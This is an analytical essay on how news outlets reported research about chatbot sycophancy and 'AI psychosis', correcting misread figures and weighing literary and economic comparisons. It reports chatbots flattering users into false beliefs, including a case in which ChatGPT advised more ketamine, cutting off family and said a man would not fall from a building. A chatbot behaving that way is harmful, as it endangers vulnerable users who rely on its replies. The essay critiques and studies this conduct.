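| Cheng and colleagues | 11 real models, then 2,405 people | Approval of users' actions; conviction of being right, willingness to repair, trust | Not measured |
| Moore and colleagues | Chat logs of 19 people | How often 28 kinds of statement occur | Real |
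| Archiwaranguprok and colleagues | Four real models answering scripted users | Whether each reply makes harm more or less likely | Written into the script |

### What the link can support

There are good reasons to discuss the simulation and the Science study together. The simulation depends on a chatbot that tends to validate its users, and the Stanford team showed that real chatbots do this. It also depends on people becoming surer of a view when a chatbot supports it, as the Stanford participants did, at least compared with people whom the chatbot had criticized. Finally, it assumes that the user keeps talking for 100 rounds. The Stanford participants said they were more likely to return to the flattering chatbot, which makes long use somewhat easier to believe.

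A less noticed Stanford result fits the simulation particularly well. In the experiment with labeled replies, flattery had a stronger effect on participants who considered its source more objective. This resembles the difference between the simulated user who takes the bot for impartial and the one who is suspicious of it. The researchers didn't control how objective participants thought the source was, so those who thought it more objective may have differed in other ways too. Still, a reporter looking for a real connection between the papers could have started with this result, but none of the combined reports mentioned it.

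The claim that Stanford confirmed the spiral is unsupported, because the experiments had no feedback loop. In the first two, the reply was a fixed text that participants could not influence. In the third, instructions fixed the chatbot's stance, and the researchers compared ratings between groups after one conversation. The experiments therefore could not have shown beliefs and replies reinforcing each other over time.

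The two studies also concern different kinds of belief. In the MIT and University of Washington paper, the simulated user is wrong about a fact, and more evidence could correct her. The Stanford study deals with whether someone behaved badly in a quarrel, which is partly a matter of values, and a person can judge himself too leniently without losing touch with reality.

Combining the studies also makes the danger look more severe and more widespread than either one does alone. Cheng and colleagues write that "almost anyone" can be susceptible to the effects of sycophantic AI, meaning feeling more justified and less inclined to apologize. The MIT paper is about near-certainty in a false belief. A reader who merges the two will conclude that almost anyone who uses a chatbot could become delusional, which neither team found.

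The number-puzzle experiment by Batista and Griffiths better fits the description "empirical confirmation", because its participants worked on a question that had a right answer, with a chatbot that responded to their guesses. None of the combined reports discussed here mentioned it.

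## The label "AI psychosis" and the figures for cases and deaths

Some of the coverage also called the danger "AI psychosis" and reported almost 300 cases, at least 14 deaths and 5 wrongful-death lawsuits. Chandra and his co-authors did not coin the term, and they took the figures from newspaper and magazine reports. Later articles cited the paper as the source, which made the figures look like research findings.

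### Where the label came from

In 2023, before the label "AI psychosis" came into use, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard asked in a Schizophrenia Bulletin editorial whether chatbots would cause delusions in people prone to psychosis. According to PsyPost, he argued that such people could find it unsettling to talk to something that seems alive but that they know is a machine, especially if it confirmed far-fetched ideas. There were no verified cases yet, so he made up examples, such as a user who thinks he and ChatGPT have devised a climate plan that will save the planet. In August 2025 he returned to the subject in an editorial subtitled "From Guesswork to Emerging Cases".

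Dupré had already used "ChatGPT psychosis" in a Futurism headline in June 2025. In August, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *What is ‘AI psychosis’ and how can ChatGPT affect your mental health?* (2025) reported that stories of people losing touch with reality had gone viral in the previous weeks, in posts that used the label "AI psychosis".

Østergaard's hypothesis was about people already at risk of psychosis, but the label "AI psychosis" leaves that out. Someone who sees only the label will probably assume that AI can cause psychosis in anyone.

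### Why psychiatrists dispute it

Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* defines psychosis as a collection of serious symptoms, including delusions, hallucinations and disorganized thoughts, that involve a significant loss of contact with reality. It also covers a study in which Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, and his colleagues examined 17 cases from media reports. They found clear signs of delusions, but no hallucinations, disordered thought or other symptoms that would suggest a chronic disorder such as schizophrenia.

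James MacCabe, who works in the Department of Psychosis Studies at the same university, told Wired in September 2025 that the term was a misnomer. He preferred "AI delusional disorder", named after an existing diagnosis for people who have delusions without other features of psychosis. He accepted that some cases may meet the criteria for a psychotic episode, but saw no evidence that AI affects anything except the delusions. O'Toole (2025) relayed these remarks to the American Dialect Society's mailing list in *AI psychosis, AI delusional disorder*.

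Press reports are weaker evidence than they look. A journalist who interviews someone months later and reads the chat logs will learn a lot about what that person believed, but may easily miss hallucinations or disordered thinking. Such a story is also newsworthy because of the delusions.

Psychiatrists can diagnose psychosis in someone who has delusions but no hallucinations. The review *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* defines psychosis as a distortion of reality that appears mainly as delusions or hallucinations. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old who believed that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a mission. He denied having hallucinations and his thinking was not disordered, but his doctors diagnosed first-episode psychosis. According to the paper, he began spending most evenings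 with a chatbot only after treatment had started.

Some cases do include hallucinations. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. In a chat log of thousands of messages, a chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she also had a low-grade fever, fluctuating confusion and total insomnia, so the chatbot may not have caused the voices.

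*Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) uses the term "AI-associated delusions", which implies less than "AI psychosis" about both the illness and its cause. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* (Hudon and Stip, 2025) keeps the popular term but calls it strictly descriptive and says it is not proposing a new syndrome.

John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School who specializes in psychosis, has a more practical objection. In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), he recalls that he expected a wave of patients after reading the news, and that it never came. He complains that people apply the label whenever AI is involved at all, which drowns out anyone whom a chatbot really did make ill. He and two co-authors propose asking what role the chatbot played:

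- As a catalyst, it triggers psychotic symptoms in someone with no history of psychotic illness.
- As an amplifier, it worsens symptoms in someone who has such a history.
- As a co-author, it encourages risky actions through a story that it and the user develop over time.
- As an object, it is what the delusion is about, for instance when someone believes that it has supernatural powers.

Most readers probably take "AI psychosis" to mean the catalyst role, which Torous considers very rare. In the object role, he says, a person developing schizophrenia would probably still develop it without the chatbot.

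### What hospital records add

In October 2026, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* applied these categories to real patients. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, looking for notes from December 2022 to April 2026 that mentioned AI. They kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and read those notes themselves. They found 28 patients whose chatbot use had worsened their psychosis, or about 1 in 7,700 of the people whose records they searched.

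They judged the chatbot to be an amplifier in 18 cases, an object in 6, a catalyst in only 3 and a co-author in none. One case didn't fit any of these roles.

Seventeen of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, a significantly larger share than among patients whose notes mentioned AI in other ways. The researchers counted an episode as the first if it was the patient's first psychiatric presentation with psychotic symptoms. Such symptoms can develop long before anyone seeks help, so the figure does not show that chatbots made 17 healthy people psychotic. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable in the early phase of psychosis.

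The 28 are probably an undercount, because a patient appears among them only if a clinician learned about the chatbot and wrote it down. Danish researchers faced the same limit when, according to PsyPost, they searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty common misspellings. Records like these also leave out anyone who became deluded but never saw a psychiatrist. That may partly explain why Torous's clinic and the newspapers give such different impressions.

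OpenAI's figure of 0.07% for possible mental health emergencies is more than five times the 0.013% that Bergson and colleagues found, and it is a share of chatbot users in a single week, not of psychiatric patients over more than three years. Bergson and colleagues say that their figure "converges" with OpenAI's, but these differences mean that it doesn't really.

### The label in the paper and in the press

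Chandra and colleagues put "AI psychosis" in quotation marks and offer "delusional spiraling" as an alternative. They describe both only in terms of belief, saying that long chatbot conversations lead users to become highly confident in outlandish ideas. Near the end, they note that they study only how beliefs form. But in the abstract they also say they will examine the link between sycophancy and "AI-induced psychosis", without putting the term in quotation marks or including that caveat. A journalist who read only the abstract could reasonably have concluded that the simulation was about a mental illness.

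The Wired article defines a delusion as a strongly held false belief that contradictory evidence cannot shake. The simulated naive user is badly misinformed but not deluded by that definition, because however strongly she believes that vaccines are dangerous, enough reassuring headlines would change her mind.

IBTimes UK correctly said that "AI psychosis" is not a diagnosis. Edwards wrote in Blaze Media of "genuine psychosis". The paper's simulation of changing beliefs cannot support that phrase, although the Vanderbilt patients show that some heavy chatbot users are psychotic.

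Headlines are often less precise than the text beneath them. *New Paper Proposes What Really Causes AI Psychosis* (Dupré, 2026), a June article on a different paper, puts the term in quotation marks in the summary but not in the headline. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* instead uses "AI delusions", which is just as short and more accurate.

### Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks

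Chandra and colleagues open their paper with Eugene Torres, whose story Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times in June 2025. Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, had been using ChatGPT for office work. He came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe and had to unplug his mind from it. He followed the chatbot's advice to take more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Hill reported that Torres, who survived, once asked whether he could fly off a 19-story building if he fully believed he could, and ChatGPT replied that he would not fall.

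Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto, started with a question about pi and became convinced that he had found a mathematical formula that could bring down the internet. Hill and Dylan Freedman told his story in the same newspaper that August, after reading his entire conversation history. Later writers kept repeating that he spent 300 hours in conversation over 21 days, a figure that comes from their article, not from the paper.

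The simulation offers a plausible explanation of how both men could go wrong without being stupid or careless, since each man's own messages helped to shape the replies he was weighing. It also fits the way Brooks came out of his delusion. He described his discovery to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which told him that it was almost certainly not real. Unlike the first chatbot, Gemini had not spent three weeks agreeing with him. It may not have been any more honest in general, since it encouraged delusions in the later test that 404 Media covered.

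The model explains much less about where the ideas came from. The simulated user half believes the falsehood from the start, but Brooks would not have half believed that he was about to break the internet when he first asked about pi. He and ChatGPT had to develop that idea together, and the simulated bot cannot invent a theory or a mission.

The model also leaves out Torres's use of ketamine, which can distort perception by itself. It cannot show that sycophancy caused either man's delusions, because that would require knowing how each man would have fared with a less agreeable chatbot.

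### Almost 300 cases, 14 deaths and 5 lawsuits

Chandra and colleagues write that the Human Line Project has "to date documented almost 300 cases", citing a 2025 feature in Bloomberg Businessweek. They cite Hill's New York Times article of 6 November 2025 for the figures on deaths and lawsuits. Those figures were therefore more than three months old when the researchers posted the paper, and older still whenever a journalist copied them.

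Etienne Brisson, a 25-year-old from Quebec, started the Human Line Project after his uncle went into the hospital. The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* dates the founding to March 2025, while Futurism's *Reality Check* puts it in the summer. Brisson began collecting stories from people who were describing their experiences on Reddit. The project now also runs an online support group and works with lawyers who are suing AI companies.

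Its count therefore consists of stories people have told, mostly about themselves or a relative. Psychiatrists did not diagnose 300 people for the project, and a rate can't be calculated without a matching number of users. The organization vets people who want to join the support group, but it began doing so because defenders of AI were trolling the meetings, and the vetting checks whether people are sincere, not whether they have a medical condition. The true number of cases could also be much higher, since most people who have had such an experience have probably never heard of the project.

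Michigan Public (2026) reported in January that the support group's membership, a separate figure, was around 200, including friends and relatives of people who had spiraled. By March it had members in 22 countries, and over three in five had no history of mental illness. In the Vanderbilt study, by contrast, 25 of the 28 patients had a history of taking psychiatric medication. Both figures may well be accurate, because a hospital's mental health records will mostly contain people who have needed treatment before, while a support group that recruits through Reddit and the news can attract people who never have.

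Press coverage also helps to bring in new members. Michigan Public reported that a man named James contacted the group after reading about it in the New York Times article on Brooks. He and Brooks are now both moderators. Brooks has been the subject of a newspaper story, an example in the paper, a founder of the support group and a plaintiff against OpenAI, so anyone adding up cases from several sources could easily count him more than once. The Stanford chat-log study recruited partly through the project, so it is not a fully independent source either.

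Chandra and colleagues write that serious cases of delusional spiraling "have been linked to" at least 14 deaths, which means only that somebody has drawn a connection. The paper also ties five wrongful-death lawsuits to delusional spiraling, but these are allegations until a court decides them. The headline of Hill's article, *Lawsuits blame ChatGPT for suicides and harmful delusions*, lists suicides and delusions separately, and a person can die by suicide after talking to a chatbot without ever having been deluded. The paper may therefore overstate how many of the deaths involved delusional spiraling. The five lawsuits also leave out people who survived, such as Brooks, so they do not measure how many users have gone to court over delusions.

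### Research made from news reports

Doctors depended on the press too. As late as June 2026, Shah and Morrin noted in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* that most accounts of the phenomenon had so far appeared in news media. Several medical reviews rely on those accounts. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues discuss cases from recent media reports in *The Rise of “AI Psychosis”*, and the review that defined psychosis above reuses cases that Morrin's team had listed. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* even lists an expert commentary as "Case 21" and a literature review as "Case 22". A reader who sees the same few people in several journals could easily think that the evidence is growing.

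*Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, a 2026 review by Chung, Bernier and Hudon in JMIR Mental Health, covers 71 news articles about 36 cases in which someone had a psychiatric crisis after using a chatbot. The researchers searched Google News, screened the first 100 results for each search, and recorded each article's account of the person, the chatbot and the outcome. They state that they did not check whether these accounts were true.

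The study's best-known result is that suicide was the outcome in 57.4% of "cases", but the abstract's use of that word is a mistake. There were only 36 cases in total. The percentage is 35 of the 61 articles for which the researchers could code an outcome, so a suicide covered in ten articles counts ten times.

The search also made deaths more prominent, because "suicide" was one of the main search terms and two of the five additional searches were "ChatGPT suicide" and "character AI suicide". The articles also date from 16 September 2025 to 19 January 2026, a period that includes the lawsuits Hill wrote about in November. The original New York Times stories about Torres and Brooks came out too early to be included.

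The choice of which cases to report can make the death rate look much higher than it is, even if every article is accurate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people have a crisis involving a chatbot and 20 of them die, a death rate of 2%. If newspapers report half of the deaths but only one in a hundred of the other crises, they will report 10 deaths and about 10 other cases, and the death rate will appear to be about 50%. If each death then gets three articles and each of the other cases gets one, deaths will account for about 75% of the articles.

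The same problem affects the comparison by age. Of the 21 articles about minors, 19 were about deaths, compared with only 17 of the 35 about adults. This could mean that chatbots are more dangerous for teenagers, that newspapers rarely report on teenagers who recover, or that a few deaths received a great deal of coverage. The review's data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

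Missing information distorts some of the other percentages. In the review's table, lawsuits came up in 93.3% of articles, but that percentage is based only on the 45 articles for which the researchers recorded anything about legal action. The 42 articles that mentioned lawsuits are 59% of all 71 reviewed.

| Count | Who counted | How a case gets in |
|---|---|---|
| 17 cases | Morrin and his team | The media reported it |
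| Almost 300 cases | Human Line Project | The project collected someone's story |
| 36 cases in 71 articles | Chung and colleagues | An article about it ranked high enough in a search |
| 28 patients | Bergson and colleagues | A clinician noted the chatbot use of a patient with a psychosis diagnosis |

Chung and colleagues list among their limitations that their percentages describe reporting, not risk, but they are less careful elsewhere. In their discussion, they conclude that chatbots "can become catalysts for psychiatric decompensation" (a breakdown), although they had just written that anecdotal reports cannot establish causes. In a plain-language article published in Stuff (2026), they ask whether media coverage reflects the true risks of chatbots for mental health. Their data cannot answer that without a separate measure of those risks to compare with the coverage.

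The review is much better evidence about journalism, and some of its findings reflect well on journalists. The most common wording was "alleged", in 33 of the 61 articles the researchers could code, and only 5 said that the chatbot had "caused" the harm. The researchers had expected many articles to claim more about causes than the evidence allowed. Journalists did worse on context. Only 4 of the 71 articles explicitly mentioned another possible explanation, and 38 did not say whether the person had a history of mental illness.

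## King Lear and other comparisons

At the end of their paper, Chandra and colleagues write that sycophancy has always been part of human life, and that literature is full of yes-men whose constant agreement leads their superiors to disaster. Their example is Shakespeare's King Lear, who in their words "is flattered into madness". They add two examples from social science: subordinates who tell a boss what he wants to hear, and adolescent friends who keep validating each other's negative thoughts, known as co-rumination. They did not simulate any of these cases, but they hope their approach can be extended to them.

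Most reports left this passage out. Shahid, Asia Business Daily and ThePrint's *Your AI chatbot keeps agreeing with you* (2026) used none of the three comparisons. The Decoder used all three and credited the researchers, but made two small changes. It wrote that Lear "lets himself be flattered", which makes him partly responsible, and that powerful people "lose touch with reality", where the researchers wrote only that they "can seem detached" from it. PPC Land also credited the researchers and kept the yes-men and the adolescents, but dropped Lear.

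On 28 March, a few days before the April coverage began, the economist Zorina Khan wrote in a blog post about flattering chatbots that King Lear "was duped by the empty flatteries of his scheming daughters". Her post, *Lies, Damned Lies and AI Sycophancy* (2026), does not mention the paper. On 8 April the public radio station Connecticut Public devoted an hour to flattery in literature, politics and AI in *Sycophancy* (2026), subtitled "From Shakespeare to AI". The program's page cites an unnamed new study showing that chatbots often flatter people, which sounds more like the Stanford study in Science than the simulation. So an article that mentions both Shakespeare and chatbots doesn't necessarily draw on the paper by Chandra and his co-authors.

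### Lear and his flatterers

In the Folger Shakespeare Library's edition of *King Lear*, the old king opens the play by dividing his realm among his three daughters. He asks which of them loves him most, so that he can be most generous to her. Goneril says she loves him "more than word can wield the matter". Regan says she feels the same, but that Goneril's description "comes too short". Cordelia answers "Nothing, my lord", and explains that she loves him as a daughter should, "no more nor less". Lear disowns her. The Earl of Kent protests that he must speak plainly when "power to flattery bows", and Lear banishes him on pain of death.

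Lear makes clear what he wants to hear before anyone replies, much as the simulated user gives her opinion before the bot picks a headline. The closest match to the model comes in act 4, when the mad king remembers his courtiers. "They flattered me like a dog," he says in the passage reprinted in *Some Textual Difficulties in Shakespeare*, and he complains that they answered "ay" and "no" to everything he said. They also told him he had white hairs in his beard before the black ones grew, meaning they called him wise when he was still a boy.

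Editors have struggled with the exact wording. They usually cite a verse in Matthew's Gospel about answering with a plain yes or no, but *Some Textual Difficulties in Shakespeare* objects that nobody explains what the verse has to do with Lear's meaning. The most natural reading is probably that the courtiers said yes when he said yes and no when he said no, which is very nearly the rule the sycophantic bot follows.

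Lear's madness fits the comparison much less well. He loses his mind while wandering in a storm, after Goneril and Regan have turned on him and stopped flattering him. When Kent calls him mad in the first scene, he is talking about a rash decision. In the act 4 speech, Lear explains that the storm exposed his courtiers. They had told him he was everything, but the rain soaked him, the thunder would not stop when he told it to, and he discovered that he was "not ague-proof", meaning that he could catch a fever.

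Lear gives up a false belief about himself at roughly the time he goes mad, whereas the simulated user becomes certain of something false while her reasoning stays perfect. The paper's "flattered into madness" is a fair reading of the play if it means that flattery led Lear to give away his kingdom, which left him at the mercy of two cruel daughters, which drove him mad. But the model covers at most the first step, so Khan's "duped" is more accurate.

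Goneril and Regan also have a motive. They want land, and as soon as they are alone they agree that they must "do something" about their father. The simulated bot has no such goal. A reader who pictures the chatbot as Goneril will imagine a scheme behind its agreement, as Dominguez did in his headline. Khan's main comparison, with Uriah Heep, the falsely humble villain of Dickens's *David Copperfield*, misleads readers in the same way.

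In the play's subplot, Edmund is a deceiver with a fixed target. He forges a letter to persuade his father, Gloucester, that Gloucester's other son, Edgar, is plotting against him. Gloucester had not suspected Edgar before, so Edmund is planting an opinion, which the simulated bot never does.

The love test arguably resembles the training of a chatbot more than a conversation with one. Lear rewards the answers he likes and gets rid of people who give different ones, so flatterers gain more and more influence over him. He had settled the elder daughters' shares beforehand, but he splits Cordelia's between them when she refuses to flatter him. Kent tells him that this is like killing the doctor and paying the fee to the disease. In effect, Lear raises the rate of sycophancy he meets, which is fixed in the simulation. He also shows one way a warning can fail when he banishes Kent, who had pointed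 out the flattery.

### Prendergast's yes-men

The paper's example from economics explains how flattery can arise without vanity or scheming. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that employees have a reason to conform to a supervisor's opinion whenever the supervisor uses his own judgment to evaluate them. In the basic setup, as described in the Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Yes Men*, a boss needs to know some number, such as the best value for part of a design. He has a rough estimate, and an employee can get a better one by working hard. If nobody will ever find out the true number, the boss can only judge the employee by how close the two estimates are.

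This works well as long as the employee has no idea what the boss thinks. His best guess at the boss's estimate is then his own best estimate of the truth, which he can improve by working harder. It stops working well once he gets a hint of the boss's view.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the boss wants a sales forecast. The employee's research points to 100 units, with a typical error of 10. He has heard that the boss expects about 80. The boss's estimate has a typical error of 20, and what the employee heard about it may be off by another 22 or so. If the employee weighs all this correctly and has no other information, his best estimate of sales is 98, because a rumor about a rough guess is weak evidence about the market. The rumor is much better evidence of what the boss thinks. The employee's best guess at the boss's own figure is 90, so he reports 90.

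The boss gets back a mixture of the employee's research and the boss's own opinion. Even if he knows that employees do this, he can't fully separate the two, because he doesn't know exactly what this employee heard about his opinion. Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay, which is meant to make employees work, in order to keep them honest. A firm whose employees want to conform is also likely to centralize more decisions than one whose employees don't.

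When developers train a chatbot on people's ratings, the ratings reward it much as pay rewards the employee. Someone who can't check a reply will tend to judge it partly by what she already believes, so replies that match her beliefs score well. Matching beliefs is easier for the chatbot than for the employee, because users often state their opinions outright. Prendergast's model is therefore a better guide than *King Lear* to where sycophancy comes from. It also supports the researchers' advice to address sycophancy directly, because in the model the employee would stop being dishonest if the firm rewarded him differently.

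The comparison has limits. Bad information hurts Prendergast's firm, but a chatbot company may profit from agreement because users engage more with agreeable bots. Developers can also check some answers, such as arithmetic, and reward the correct ones, so the argument is strongest for questions whose answers nobody can check.

Prendergast's boss isn't deluded either. He loses useful information, but he understands the incentives he has created. Prendergast's model therefore doesn't show that yes-men make powerful people lose touch with reality, which Chandra and colleagues present only as a common explanation. The Decoder and PPC Land both repeated that explanation without mentioning Prendergast, so their readers didn't learn why a sensible employee would flatter a boss.

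### Friends who dwell on problems together

For co-rumination, the researchers cite A. J. Rose's *Co-Rumination in the Friendships of Girls and Boys* (*Child Development*, 2002). Rose surveyed schoolchildren about how much they and their friends talked over problems and dwelt on bad feelings. Those who did so more tended to have closer friendships but also more symptoms of anxiety and depression. Chandra and colleagues describe co-rumination as "leading to" anxiety and depression, which is a little stronger than a single survey can support, since anxious children may also look for friends to worry with.

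Unlike the figures in the Lear and yes-men comparisons, the two friends are equals and each affects the other. The simulated bot has no beliefs or moods for the user to change, so in this respect the friends are more like the people and chatbots in the April study of real chat logs.

But a friend's worries may be realistic, and the harm Rose studied was distress, not certainty about something false. Chandra and colleagues use the term "catastrophic spirals" much more loosely for co-rumination than they do in their simulation. It would also be odd to blame either friend, since each may be trying to comfort the other.

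### Mirrors and echo chambers

Writers who didn't use the paper's comparisons often supplied their own, and the most popular was the mirror. In Blaze Media, Edwards compared chatbots to a hall of mirrors, which produces "confusion and delusion". He added that people who could manipulate reflections once had a reputation for near-magical powers. The image suits his argument that the engineers are at fault, because someone has to build a hall of mirrors and decide where each mirror goes.

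HRExaminer compared chatbots to the magic mirror from *Snow White*, writing that when people ask a chatbot who is the fairest, the answer is always "You are, of course." The article blames the way companies design and train their products, not the people who use them. The word "always" is as absolute as two mistaken claims in the same article, that the spiral happened in every run of the model and that the remedies "don't work at all".

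The fairy tale is also an awkward choice, because the mirror in *Snow White* tells the truth, and the queen is furious when it names someone else as the fairest. SilentRoom Journal's July essay *A Very Expensive Mirror That Always Agrees With You* gets the story right. In its version, the honest mirror "ended up talking to nobody", and modern AI has learned to agree. On this reading, the mirror resembles Cordelia, and an audience that punishes honesty is partly to blame.

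The echo chamber comparison predates the paper. The psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin spoke of an "echo chamber for one" in Scientific American the year before. IBTimes UK wrote of a "personalised echo chamber" and explained that chatbots aren't trying to mislead anyone, but that training them to be helpful and engaging can have unintended effects. A United Nations University blog post used the echo chamber comparison in its title, and its opening paragraph compared the chatbot to a mirror that reflects the user's beliefs "slightly amplified, every single time". The post ended by describing the chatbot's loyalty to the user as a design choice, which places more responsibility on the companies than IBTimes UK did.

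Both images leave out why an ideal reasoner can go wrong. A mirror or an echo only returns what people put in, and someone who knew she was hearing her own opinion would learn nothing from it. The simulated user takes the bot's headlines for independent news. Her confidence grows as she adds them up, so the bot doesn't need to amplify anything. A closer comparison would be an echo that she mistook for another person's voice.

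In *We May Not Like it, But we Need a Draupadi to Laugh*, a 4 April column about the MIT research, the psychologist Kirti Tarang Pande (2026) uses several images for the chatbot. One is Dwight from the television comedy *The Office*, who cheers his boss on when the boss announces that he will jump off a building. Dwight resembles the simulated bot more closely than Lear's daughters do, because he has no scheme of his own and backs whatever his boss has just said.

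Pande nevertheless writes that "the fault is not with technology" and that the problem is psychological, because people crave validation. The paper's simulation does not support this, since its user has no craving for validation and still falls into delusional spirals. Pande may still be right about some real people, since participants in the Stanford experiments preferred the flattering replies.

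Pande's title refers to a story from the *Mahabharata*, the Indian epic, in which Prince Duryodhana mistakes a reflective surface for solid ground and falls. Draupadi laughs, and he realizes his mistake. Pande argues that people need someone who will make them see their mistakes in this way. The simulated user has no such person, but Allan Brooks eventually found a substitute in Gemini.

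## Coverage from August to November 2026

Three English-language pieces about the simulation had appeared by late August 2026, six months after Chandra and his co-authors posted the paper. PPC Land published a long account on 26 August. The newsletter Ninzaverse had sent out its piece by the 25th, and ThePrint, an Indian news site, had posted an undated article by the 26th. ThePrint shows the current date at the top of its pages, so a reader who opened the article in November could have thought it was new.

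### No known trigger

It is not known why the paper became news again. It was still in its first version, and none of the three pieces mentions a journal, a conference, a university press release or a viral post. The Cognitive Science Society held its annual meeting in Rio de Janeiro in July (Princeton University, 2026). The paper would have suited that audience, but it is unclear whether it was presented there.

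Two of the three pieces that seem to have appeared within two days may have come out earlier, so their timing may not point to a common prompt. Coverage had not really stopped before then, either. The online-safety organization CyberPeace had a summary of the paper online by early July. 快科技's *AI幻觉最可怕的人类副作用出现了* (2026) ("The most frightening human side effect of AI hallucinations has appeared"), published on a Chinese technology site on 28 July, discussed the paper at length.

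Lawsuits also put sycophancy in the news. According to PPC Land, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI on 1 June in a complaint that emphasized the sycophancy of GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model. A wrongful-death suit ten days later alleged that training for sycophancy was a product defect. An editor looking for research related to these stories could have found the paper at any time.

Coverage continued into the autumn in Spanish, Chinese and Portuguese. *El peligro de usar a ChatGPT como tu terapeuta* ("The danger of using ChatGPT as your therapist") (Vazquez, 2026) appeared on a Mexican science site on 12 September and credits the technology site Xataka. On 13 October the Taiwanese portal Yam News published *2026迎合的算法AI如何將理性人推入妄想螺旋* (張, 2026), on how agreeable AI pushes rational people into delusional spirals. The Brazilian newspaper Gazeta do Povo ran *MIT revela como chatbots levam usuários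 racionais ao delírio* ("MIT reveals how chatbots lead rational users into delusion") (Mafra, 2026) on 19 November. This was a question-and-answer digest of an earlier report in the same newspaper, with a photo uploaded on 1 September, so it isn't a sign of fresh news in November.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

PPC Land, a trade site for advertisers, gave the fullest technical account. It listed the user's starting belief, the strength of the evidence, the number of rounds and conversations, and the programming language and graphics chip the researchers used. It then asked what the result meant for its readers.

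OpenAI had begun selling advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February, thirteen days before Chandra and his co-authors posted the paper. PPC Land reported that the business passed $100 million in annualized revenue within six weeks, and that advertisements later appeared in 26% of ChatGPT conversations on desktop computers in the United States. It argued that warmer, more validating conversations last longer and so leave more room for advertisements. It acknowledged that the paper does not claim advertising causes sycophancy, but said the model does establish that what benefits advertisers and what worries clinicians are "not separable at the mechanism level".

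The paper supports the first part of PPC Land's argument, since it also links sycophancy to engagement, but not the conclusion. In the simulation, the sycophancy rate and the length of the conversation are separate settings, and every conversation lasts 100 rounds however much the bot flatters. The simulation therefore can't show that flattery keeps people talking, or whether real users would leave if a bot flattered them less. The Stanford experiments, in which participants were more willing to return to a flattering chatbot, would have been better evidence, but PPC Land didn't use them.

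Longer conversations are not always more dangerous in the model. When the bot flatters in every reply, the naive user (who assumes the bot is impartial) becomes nearly certain after about 17 rounds on average, so most of the remaining rounds don't change the outcome.

PPC Land also makes a sound point for its industry. Many companies treat chatbots that look up answers and cite sources as the cure for unreliable AI, yet the researchers' truthful but flattering chatbot, which represents this kind, still misled some users.

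The article also says that, "on the model's own numbers", telling people they are talking to an AI is a weaker remedy than warning them about sycophancy. That is probably true, but the model has no numbers for such a notice. The simulated user mistakenly thinks the bot is impartial, and she could think so even if she knew it was a machine. The article would have done better to cite the results of Ibrahim and colleagues, who had tested both kinds of label on people in June.

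### Ten rounds and the 99% threshold

Two of the later reports misstated when users become certain of the falsehood. 張 wrote that with a sycophancy rate of 0.8, an initially rational user is extremely likely to reach 99% confidence in the falsehood within 10 rounds. This cannot happen in the model, because ten alarming replies in a row bring the naive user to only 98.3%, and she needs at least twelve to reach 99%.

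Naive users can cross the line in round 12 at the earliest, and only after twelve alarming replies in a row. Multiplying the chances of an alarming reply from round to round shows that about 2.6% of them do so. By round 100, about 44% have crossed it. The mistake may come from the paper's graph of ten sample conversations at this sycophancy rate, which someone may have misread as ten rounds.

PPC Land makes a smaller error. It first defines the event correctly, as a user crossing 99% at some point. But it later writes that a bot flattering one time in ten raises the odds that a user "ends" a hundred-turn conversation at that level, and its summary says half of conversations with an always-flattering bot "ended" there.

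The difference between crossing the threshold and ending past it matters most when the bot rarely flatters, because its impartial replies tend to bring a deluded user back. With a fully impartial bot, about 0.7% of naive users ever cross the threshold, but only about 0.09% are still past it after round 100. With a bot that flatters one time in ten, about 3% cross it and roughly 1% end there. These figures follow from the paper's definitions. PPC Land is therefore right that a little flattery raises the risk, but anyone who used its wording to read the paper's graph would get the wrong risk. With a bot that always flatters, hardly anyone who crosses the threshold comes back, so the summary's "ended" is practically correct.

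張 also calls the paper "ironclad mathematical proof" and says that sycophancy is a structural mathematical necessity, not a fixable bug. But the sycophancy rate in the model is a setting, and the researchers did reduce it to zero. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the article's opening section, which reports that OpenAI has made its chatbot less sycophantic.

### What readers learned about the remedies

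ThePrint named all four researchers and reported that they had used mathematical modeling and computer simulations. It explained that a chatbot can stay factually accurate and still mislead by choosing its facts. But it left out the test of warnings, which were a better remedy than the one it covered.

Vazquez misdescribed the second remedy. He wrote that the researchers tested a warning about chatbots' tendency to make up data, but the simulated users in the paper knew that their bot might flatter them. A warning about invented data would not prepare anyone for a chatbot that flatters by selecting only true statements.

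Mafra covered the warnings better than most. He wrote that they reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. He also correctly reported that warned users are better at resisting a bot that lies outright than one that selects which true facts to present, a finding Asia Business Daily had misreported.

Mafra's explanation is less accurate. He says the model indicates that the human brain has difficulty neutralizing other people's agendas, even when it knows about them. The model does not represent the brain, and its informed user has no such difficulty, since she discounts each reply by the right amount given what she knows. Mafra also calls truth filters and warnings superficial corrections, while the researchers describe both as valuable but incomplete.

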